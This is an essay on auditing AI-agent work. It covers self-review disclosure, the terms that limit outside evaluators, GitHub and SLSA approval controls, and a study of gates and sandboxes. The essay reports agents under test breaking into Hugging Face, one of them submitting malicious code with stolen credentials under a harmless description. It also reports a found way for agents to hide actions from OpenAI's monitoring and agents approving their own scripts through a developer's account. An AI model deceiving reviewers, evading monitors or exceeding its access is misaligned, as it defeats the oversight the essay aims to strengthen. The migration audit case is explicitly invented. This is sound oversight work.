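These experiments mostly involved strangers making one-off estimates that they couldn't check. An auditor reads a run record professionally, feels little social pressure from the developer and can often rerun a test. The developer's warning can also do less harm, because a self-review that catches only a tenth of faults can't become much weaker as evidence. But the experiments on advisers give some reason to worry that the developer may take less care over the work itself after declaring that nobody else will check it.

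The greater danger for customers is probably that they discount too little. If a customer reads "reviewed by its author" and cuts the likelihood ratio from 10 to 5, they will put the chance of a fault at 2.2% when it is really 9.1%. The firm can help by writing "no independent review" instead of leaving the customer to choose a discount. It can also put a few refunds calculated by the finance department next to the self-review, as the 2011 experiments suggest.

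### What Anthropic and METR disclosed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. This disclosure is useful because readers now know that the rater may share blind spots with the system it rates and could be lenient towards it. Anthropic's earlier admission that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped debug its own evaluations was also useful.

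But the reader can't tell from this how far to adjust the 26%, or in which direction. To show that, someone outside Anthropic would have to rate a sample of the same work and publish the differences. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the assessment of risks from automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. According to its list of publications, METR reviewed the equivalent section of the August risk report in November. These reviews test Anthropic's argument about risk, not whether a model rated each piece of work correctly.

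METR also took part in the most detailed disclosure of the year. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

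| Subject | What the investigators disclosed | Consequence for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with them | Silence on other questions is not reassurance |
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits | They could read only a small part of the material themselves |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models | Their work depended on OpenAI's continued help |
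| Records | OpenAI supplied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI could have left something out |
| Tools | GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol | Findings about the agents' motives may be too charitable |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Some supporting detail is missing |

The investigators also disclosed what they had rechecked. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the action behind each one, and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They found no sign that agents had deleted messages from the collection, but couldn't rule it out, because OpenAI retrieved the messages after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held them.

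They are also frank about GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The model analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning it was. The investigators saw no case of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

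Greenblatt (2026), in a post about the investigation, says the agreement excluded assessing OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigators also hadn't seen OpenAI's separate report before publication, so their work does not confirm it. Sources differ on the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but that almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later.

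Some readers thought the terms disqualified the work. One commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argues that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Others object to the narrow questions and to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. Another replies that OpenAI let the investigators return twice when their data proved too limited.

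Nearly every fact behind these criticisms comes from the investigators' own report, which is good evidence that the disclosure worked. Readers knew enough to disagree about how much weight the findings deserved. But the disclosure left the excluded questions unanswered. The investigators also could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

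In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also acknowledged a less visible pressure: its need for good working relationships with companies had affected its judgement. It had been slow to contest redactions and in some cases had left out an unflattering claim. Readers can infer the direction of the bias from this disclosure and give more weight to the remaining criticisms than to the reassurances, but they cannot recover the omitted claims.

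### Who controls what evaluators publish

A disclosure is much less useful if the party under examination can edit it. Editorial control became a public dispute in autumn 2026, when AI companies agreed to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence.

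According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that its previous evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

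The terms have varied a good deal in practice. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in July and August METR and Redwood tested how OpenAI monitors its agents. The thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms that Apollo Research published after OpenAI signed agreements with it and three other evaluators on 16 November. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report on Anthropic's three levels of evaluator.

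| Evaluation | The company's power over publication | What the evaluator may disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Whether anything important to the conclusions was missing |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Only a broad summary became public, and OpenAI could redact it | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
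| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Anthropic's lowest level, including SecureBio | Anthropic must give permission to publish | Not reported |
| Anthropic's middle level | The evaluator can publish without approval | Not reported |
| METR at Anthropic's highest level | Anthropic may request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | The nature of each removal, and whether METR thinks it justified |

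The last column matters more than it may seem. Suppose an evaluator finds 90% of serious faults, and the company can remove half of those findings without leaving a trace. The public report on a faulty system will then look clean 55% of the time, so a clean report has a ratio of about 1.8 instead of 10. If the evaluator can state that a removal affected its conclusions, those reports no longer look clean and the ratio returns to 10, even though the details remain secret. So evaluators can agree to withhold a lot of technical detail without much loss to the reader, but they should keep the right to disclose how a redaction affected their findings.

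Apollo's terms include a sensible version of this for interviews. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions. The monitoring exercise had weaker terms, and readers miss information as a result. METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, but the public can't read the 61-page report they gave OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

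An opinion article in the Financial Express distinguishes correcting an evaluator's facts from controlling its conclusions. It proposes letting companies challenge errors and having an independent security expert decide which details are too dangerous to print. The reasons for any redaction, and any serious disagreement, would still go on the record.

Access and money can bias a report before anyone edits it. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is funding the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful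 because they want companies to let them back in. One proposal would remove part of the conflict by having companies and governments pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. Publishing the Accenture contract would disclose the conflict without reducing it.

### Writing a disclosure that a reader can use

Developers often mention a check without explaining how it was separate from the work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* surveyed sources and found four that clearly described an independent validator and 36 that did so only partially. Many of the 36 mentioned a test, critic or reviewer but left the separation vague. One person classified all the sources, so the exact split between clear and partial descriptions is uncertain. The paper recommends that developers document the validator, its evidence, how that evidence differs from what the agent relied on, and what happens when the check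 fails.

For a run with combined roles, the disclosure should cover a little more:

1. The roles that one party held, and the name of that party.
2. The exact items affected, such as version 7 of the refund script.
3. The models, prompts, tools and data that the agents in those roles shared.
4. Who wrote each record, and who could have changed it.
5. What somebody else rechecked, from which inputs, and what they did about any failure.
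6. The claims that the record cannot support.

Here is a disclosure that would satisfy almost nobody's questions about the refund run:

> This change was developed with AI assistance. An automated review found no issues. Some team members may have performed more than one role.

A customer can't tell from this who reviewed what, or whether the review counts for anything. An adequate version isn't much longer:

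> The developer operated this run and also controlled the agent that reviewed it, so version 7 of the refund script has had no independent review. The coding and review agents used the same model and worked from briefs written by the same orchestrator. Their transcripts come from the developer's laptop, where the developer could have changed them. The finance systems team reran its test suite on version 7, and every test passed. The suite contains no partial refunds, and nobody else has checked any, so this record supports the claim that version 7 passes the suite but not that it handles partial refunds correctly.

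The last two sentences matter most because they keep a reader from drawing a false conclusion about refunds from a true statement about the tests. The developer should put them near the top of the record, before the clean report, because a reader who has already accepted the report may not go back and discount it.

Readers can more readily believe the developer's admission that there was no independent review, because the developer has no obvious reason to invent it. The claim that the finance systems team did a rerun favours the developer, so it needs a record from that team. Ideally, someone other than the developer would write the whole disclosure from the role table, which would also make it harder to leave out an embarrassing overlap.

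### When disclosure is not enough

Whether a firm may declare a combination of roles instead of forbidding it should depend on how much harm a fault could do, whether the firm could undo the harm, and whether outsiders could find the fault by rechecking the result. If a customer's records are deleted, for example, the firm can't restore them by declaring the combination, however candidly.

The firm should forbid the combination if a fault could do serious harm and either nobody could fully undo the harm or outsiders couldn't recheck the result from the original inputs. Otherwise it can allow the combination and disclose it.

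| Could a fault do serious harm? | Could the firm undo it? | Could outsiders recheck the result? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Disclose |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Disclose, and have another party recheck a sample |
| Yes | Yes | No | Forbid |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Forbid |

A new invoice layout belongs in the first row. The refund script belongs in the second, because the firm should add up the harm over everything the run affects. One wrong refund costs a penny, but two million would cost the firm £20,000. The firm can correct the accounts, and the finance department can recalculate any refund from the invoice, so disclosing the combination is acceptable if the department actually checks some refunds.

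The third row exists because a firm can undo only the faults that somebody notices. If the script deleted the original invoices after each refund, the firm could still repay a customer in principle, but no outsider could find out who was owed money. An agent that permanently erases customers' records belongs in the last row. A later check couldn't restore the records, and having another party check the list before the agent acts would already separate the roles. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly accepts automated checks for minor, reversible actions and suggests stronger separation for consequential changes.

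The firm should decide which row applies before the run starts, because a developer who decides afterwards, with a deadline approaching, can usually find a reason to call the harm small. If the firm has nobody to take the second role, it can bring in an outsider for that run or not do the run. Government auditors may disclose the combination instead because the law gives them no choice, but a firm doesn't have that excuse merely because separation is inconvenient.

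A company's claim that its unreleased AI model is safe belongs in the third row at best, because the possible harm is serious and outsiders can't rerun the tests without the company's permission. Under this rule, the company should not also decide which of an evaluator's findings can be published, even if it discloses that it has that power.

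## Auditing and repairing one set of runs

The case below is invented, including its results and working times. The billing firm has bought a competitor with 40 branches, each of which kept its invoices in its own format. One developer assigns several agents of one model family to move the invoices into the firm's database. In September 2026 the agents complete 40 runs, one per branch. In each run they write a script that converts the branch's invoices, test it, review it and load the results. They propose the scripts on GitHub through an account called migration-bot. The approvals come from the developer's account, which the agents can also use.

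The developer then reports, "We migrated, tested, reviewed and approved all 40 branches." The finance director asks an outside auditor whether the firm can rely on this. The IT department plans to delete the branches' old files at the end of October, and nobody could recheck the runs without them, so the auditor first asks the department to keep the files and make them read-only.

### The claim and the records

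Zhao provides a worksheet for turning a statement like the developer's into a claim that someone can check. The auditor fills it in before opening any records.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "We migrated, tested, reviewed and approved all 40 branches" |
| Policy and version | The finance department's mapping, version 3, which explains how each old entry should look in the new database |
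| Actions and period | The 40 loads of September 2026 |
| Records | The old files, the new database and its log, and the agents' log |
| Decision rule | One invoice that is missing, duplicated or wrongly converted contradicts the claim. Supporting it requires a full comparison for all 40 branches. Anything else leaves it undecidable. |
| Out of reach | Whether the developer read a script before the approval |

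The claim to audit is therefore that all 40 loads followed version 3 of the mapping. This leaves out the developer's words "reviewed and approved", which the auditor can assess using the role table.

| Role | Account in the record | Controlling party |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | migration-bot | Developer |
| Implementer of the scripts and tests | migration-bot | Developer |
| Reviewer | migration-bot | Developer |
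| Approver | Developer | Developer, though an agent may have made the decision |

One party held every role, so the runs had no independent review or second decision. Only the mapping came from someone else. The auditor then marks who wrote each record.

| Record | Writer | Could the developer have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' log, test results and review reports | The agents and their harness | Yes |
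| Approvals | GitHub | No, but the developer could have changed the approval rule |
| Database log | The database server | No, only the database administrator could |
| Old invoice files | The branches' former staff | No, IT holds the archive |

Before any repair, the auditor can say that GitHub holds 40 approved scripts and that the claim about the invoices is undecidable. The auditor can still make a rough estimate using figures from earlier examples. If a tenth of such runs are faulty, four of the 40 would be. Passing tests written by the implementer have a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which would lower the estimate to about two, assuming the tests actually ran and passed. The reviews, done by agents of the same model family, would add very little evidence, and the approvals would add none.

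### Three cheaper checks

The auditor applies the cheapest compensating controls first, because a single bad invoice contradicts the claim and could make the more expensive controls unnecessary.

**Rerunning a deterministic check**, one that always gives the same answer for the same inputs, takes two hours. The database administrator takes the old files from the archive, runs the approved version of each script on a spare database, and compares the result with the live database. She also reruns the agents' tests and compares the number of entries and the sum of the amounts before and after conversion. Everything matches for all 40 branches. This shows that the tests do pass and that the live data came from the approved scripts, but not that the scripts interpret the mapping correctly.

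**Reconciling the two logs** takes half a day. The administrator checks each load in the agents' log against the database's log to see whether it happened. She then checks each load in the database's log against the agents' log to see whether the agents' log is complete. All 40 loads in the agents' log happened, but the database's log contains 43. The database had rejected the other three and kept none of their data, so the gap doesn't affect the invoices. The auditor reports it as a separate finding about record-keeping. If the database had kept one of those loads, the auditor would have had that load's branch fully rechecked, in addition to any random sample.

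**Writing held-out cases** takes two days. A finance clerk who hasn't seen the scripts or tests takes three paper invoices from each branch and works out from the mapping how each should look in the database. All 120 match. If the ratio of 6.1 from the earlier held-out example applied here, the expected number of faulty runs would fall from about two to 0.7. But nobody has measured how many misreadings the clerk's cases would catch, so a sceptic may reasonably still expect about two faulty runs.

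### Re-performing a random sample

A second developer now repeats the conversion for some branches, using the old files and the mapping without opening the agents' scripts, and compares every invoice with the live database. Each branch takes half a day. The auditor picks the branches at random after the data are frozen, so the first developer can't prepare for the choice.

If two of the 40 runs are faulty and the second developer re-performs n of them,

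chance of finding at least one = 1 − (40 − n)/40 × (39 − n)/39

For n = 10, this is 1 − 30/40 × 29/39, or 44%. The table also gives the chances for one and four faulty runs.

| Runs re-performed | Working days | If 1 is faulty | If 2 are faulty | If 4 are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25% | 44% | 70% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| 31 | 15.5 | 78% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 40 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

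These figures assume that re-performance never misses a fault. If it missed one faulty run in ten, the chance of finding at least one of two faulty runs would fall from 44% to 40% for a sample of ten, and from 95% to 91% for a sample of 31.

A clean sample of ten runs is weak evidence that there are no faulty runs rather than two, because it is only about 1.8 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.56) if there are none. The ratio rises to 4.1 for a sample of 20 and about 22 for 31. With so few runs in total, a firm willing to re-perform 31 might as well spend another four and a half days and re-perform them all.

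Small samples are much better at finding a fault that every script shares, and such faults are a particular danger when all the agents use one model family. If the agents had misread the mapping in the same way for every branch, the second developer would find the error in the first run they re-performed.

### One fault or none

The auditor chooses a sample of ten runs. Even if all ten are clean, the claim about all 40 is still undecidable, because nobody has fully compared the other 30. Zhao's method doesn't cover sampling, so the auditor has to explain separately what the sample rules out. If ten or more of the 40 runs were faulty, a sample of ten would be clean less than 4% of the time. A clean sample therefore makes the auditor fairly confident that fewer than ten runs are faulty, but not that none are.

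Suppose instead that the second developer finds a fault in branch 17. The old file recorded a £50 credit note as 50 with the letter C beside it. The mapping requires −50, but the script loaded it as an ordinary invoice for £50. The administrator's totals matched because the amount was positive before and after conversion. The clerk missed the fault because branch 17 filed its paper credit notes separately, so the clerk's three cases included none.

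This one fault contradicts the claim, even if the other 39 loads are fine. One faulty load in ten suggests four in 40, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to 14. Now that the auditor knows the cause, the administrator can search the whole database for credit notes with positive amounts, which takes an hour. She finds more in branch 33.

The developer can have the agents correct both scripts, and the second developer can re-perform both loads. The firm may then make a new claim about the corrected data, but the claim about the September loads remains false. A fault got past all three cheaper checks in branch 17, so the firm has less reason to trust those checks in the other 29 branches and should pay for the remaining re-performance.

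### The final audit statement

The auditor writes this statement before the corrections:

> The claim that all 40 loads of September 2026 followed version 3 of the finance department's mapping is false, because the scripts loaded credit notes as ordinary invoices in branches 17 and 33. A second developer re-performed ten loads that the auditor picked at random and found a fault only in branch 17. A search for the same fault identified branch 33. Nobody has re-performed the other 29 loads. The evidence for them is a rerun of the agents' scripts and tests, matching totals, and three hand-worked cases per branch, and branch 17 had passed all of these checks too. One developer controlled both the agents that wrote, tested and reviewed every script and the account that approved the scripts. All the agents used one model family. Nobody independently reviewed the scripts or gave a second approval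 before the loads, and the records do not show whether a person decided any of the approvals. The agents' log leaves out three loads that the database rejected. The same developer could have changed that log but not the database's own. Everyone who rechecked the loads works for the firm.

If the sample were clean, the first two paragraphs would instead report that the second developer had re-performed ten loads and found no fault, that the claim about all 40 remained undecided, and that a sample of this size could miss several faulty loads. The disclosure about the developer's roles would stay the same, because rechecking the data afterwards doesn't change who reviewed or approved the scripts.

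### Keeping agents' approvals from counting

The firm could avoid most of these repairs next time by changing its GitHub settings. The first step is to give each kind of agent its own identity, so that a reader can distinguish an agent's actions from the developer's. Manji points out that on GitHub, the permission to open pull requests also allows an identity to submit reviews, so the rule that counts approvals has to exclude agents as well.

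A team can list only people in the *code-owners file*, which names who is responsible for each part of the code, and require a code owner's approval. When a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. If the list includes the developer who runs the agents, that developer can still approve the scripts alone.

The firm can also require approval from a particular team. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives an example that fits the migration well, in which a data platform team reviews every change to files ending in .sql, the usual ending for database scripts. No one on the team should have taken part in the run. An auditor should also check how many approvals the rule requires, because GitHub allows zero. At that setting, the team is asked for a review, but the change can go through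 without one.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that approvals from its reviewing agent don't count unless an administrator turns them on, and that administrators can limit them to certain files. The firm should leave them off for migration scripts. People should approve with a login or security key that no agent session can reach, or the separate identities will achieve little.

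### Approving the latest version

GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two settings that help tie an approval to the version that goes live. One cancels an approval if the changes in the pull request differ from those the reviewer approved. The other requires the latest *push* (upload of changes) to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. GitHub recommends the first for teams worried that someone might slip new content into an approved pull request.

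The second setting compares accounts without checking who controls them, so it would accept a script that migration-bot uploaded and the developer's account approved. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval when its own coding agent did the work. But the firm shouldn't assume that this protection covers an account it set up itself, so it also needs the rule requiring another team's approval.

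### Protecting the rules

By default, GitHub's branch protection doesn't apply to administrators, so the firm has to turn on the setting that forbids bypassing it. Even then, anyone with administrator rights, or a role that allows editing the rules, can change or delete them. No agent should have either, or be on the list of those allowed to bypass a rule.

Anyone with ordinary write access to the code, including an agent, can report required tests of their own work as passed, unless the firm names the one application whose results it will accept. They can also dismiss an unavailable reviewer's request for changes, unless the firm restricts who may do so. Neither action requires changing the protection settings. GitHub also allows a merge when a required test has been skipped.

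These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence on how well they work together for agents. Manji's checklist for teams has eight items, and Bashi AI had only one in place during the study, a merge tool that reads the required test's result on the exact version. Manji had also recomputed the merge results once, but not on a schedule. The team hadn't yet tested separate agent identities, a code-owners list limited to people, approval of the latest push by someone other than the pusher, or protection settings that only people can change. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using the lead's account.

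Manji also doesn't know how one of the settings would have worked there. In some of the 71 merges that depended on an agent-submitted approval, the lead's account had made the last push, to bring the branch up to date. It depends on whether GitHub would count such an update as a push that needs someone else's approval.

### Two people under SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework for showing how an organisation produced its software. SLSA's *Source* has four levels for the handling of code. The highest requires two "trusted persons", either the uploader and a reviewer or two reviewers, to agree to the final version of each change to a protected branch before it goes in.

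A trusted person must be a human authorised by the organisation, so the requirement is stricter for agents than for people. If migration-bot uploads a script under its own identity, the uploader isn't a trusted person, and two trusted people have to review the script. The approvals in the migration case involved at most one trusted person. SLSA doesn't specify whether a script that an agent uploads through a person's account counts as that person's change, but a firm that relied on counting it that way would have a weak record.

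The framework allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", and its examples include bots that migrate existing code from one repository to another. The agents here wrote new scripts instead. The framework also requires that no one party can influence a trusted robot's identity or code, but the developer could change the agents' instructions at any time.

SLSA also requires *continuity*. If a firm turns a control off and merges a change, it has to start its claim again from a later version. Bashi AI's ten-second suspension of its approval rule would have forced it to do this. When a record looks perfect, an auditor can therefore usefully ask since what date the rule has applied without a break.

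Even full compliance wouldn't prove the migration correct. SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security of the code, and two people could easily approve a secure script that mishandles credit notes.

### What separation costs

Jing measured one way of separating an agent's roles. A *planner* drafts each action, and a *policy gate* applies fixed rules to allow it, refuse it or require approval. An *executor* carries out only what the gate has cleared, and an *auditor* checks the log on a schedule. The agent can't modify the gate, its rules or the log.

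Jing tested eight versions of the system on up to 313 cases, including ordinary tasks, openly dangerous commands, and disguised dangerous commands. The table shows results for the disguised commands that could run and for 54 harmless tasks.

| Version | Disguised attacks that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
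| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A *sandbox* is a restriction by the operating system on what a program can reach. Adding one cut successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%, but it also caused all the refusals of harmless tasks. Most of these refusals seem avoidable, because the gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox blocked. Jing first counted 20.4% of harmless tasks as refused, then corrected this to 11.1% by removing cases that the real sandbox would have allowed. At that rate, about four in every 40 harmless tasks would stop and need a person's attention. With only 54 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%.

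The experiment also supports tying an approval to an exact version. In an early design, someone could obtain approval for a file, replace the file and run the replacement. When the executor rechecked the file just before running it, the system blocked 90.3% of attacks that altered work after approval or misused an approval, up from 61.3%. Jing also made each approval valid only once, after finding that the system accepted approvals that had already been used.

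Written instructions were a poor substitute. Jing told three models to seek approval before any dangerous action, then gave them 59 disguised attacks. Claude Opus 5 let 89.8% of them through, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The attacks were a sample of the full set, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but the gap is very large.

The results are less informative about separating people. Jing counted an action that needed approval as if the agent had approved it itself, so the table leaves out any benefit from a person who refuses. The study also didn't test agents that work together to evade the controls. The 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox on one Windows computer. A trial of 66 attacks on the real sandbox gave a similar 7.6%, but the five attacks that succeeded were different from the five the model predicted.

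Jing's figures also leave out the time people spend waiting for one another. At Bashi AI, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the approval rule began to apply to everyone. Merges per week nearly tripled between the same two periods, and the team also changed how it tested and merged code, so Manji doesn't attribute the delay to the rule.

If the second developer spent an hour reviewing each of the 40 migration scripts, the review would take five working days, as long as re-performing ten loads afterwards. Reviewing a script is less thorough than fully re-performing a load, but the review would cover every script, and the second developer could stop a faulty one before it reached the live database.
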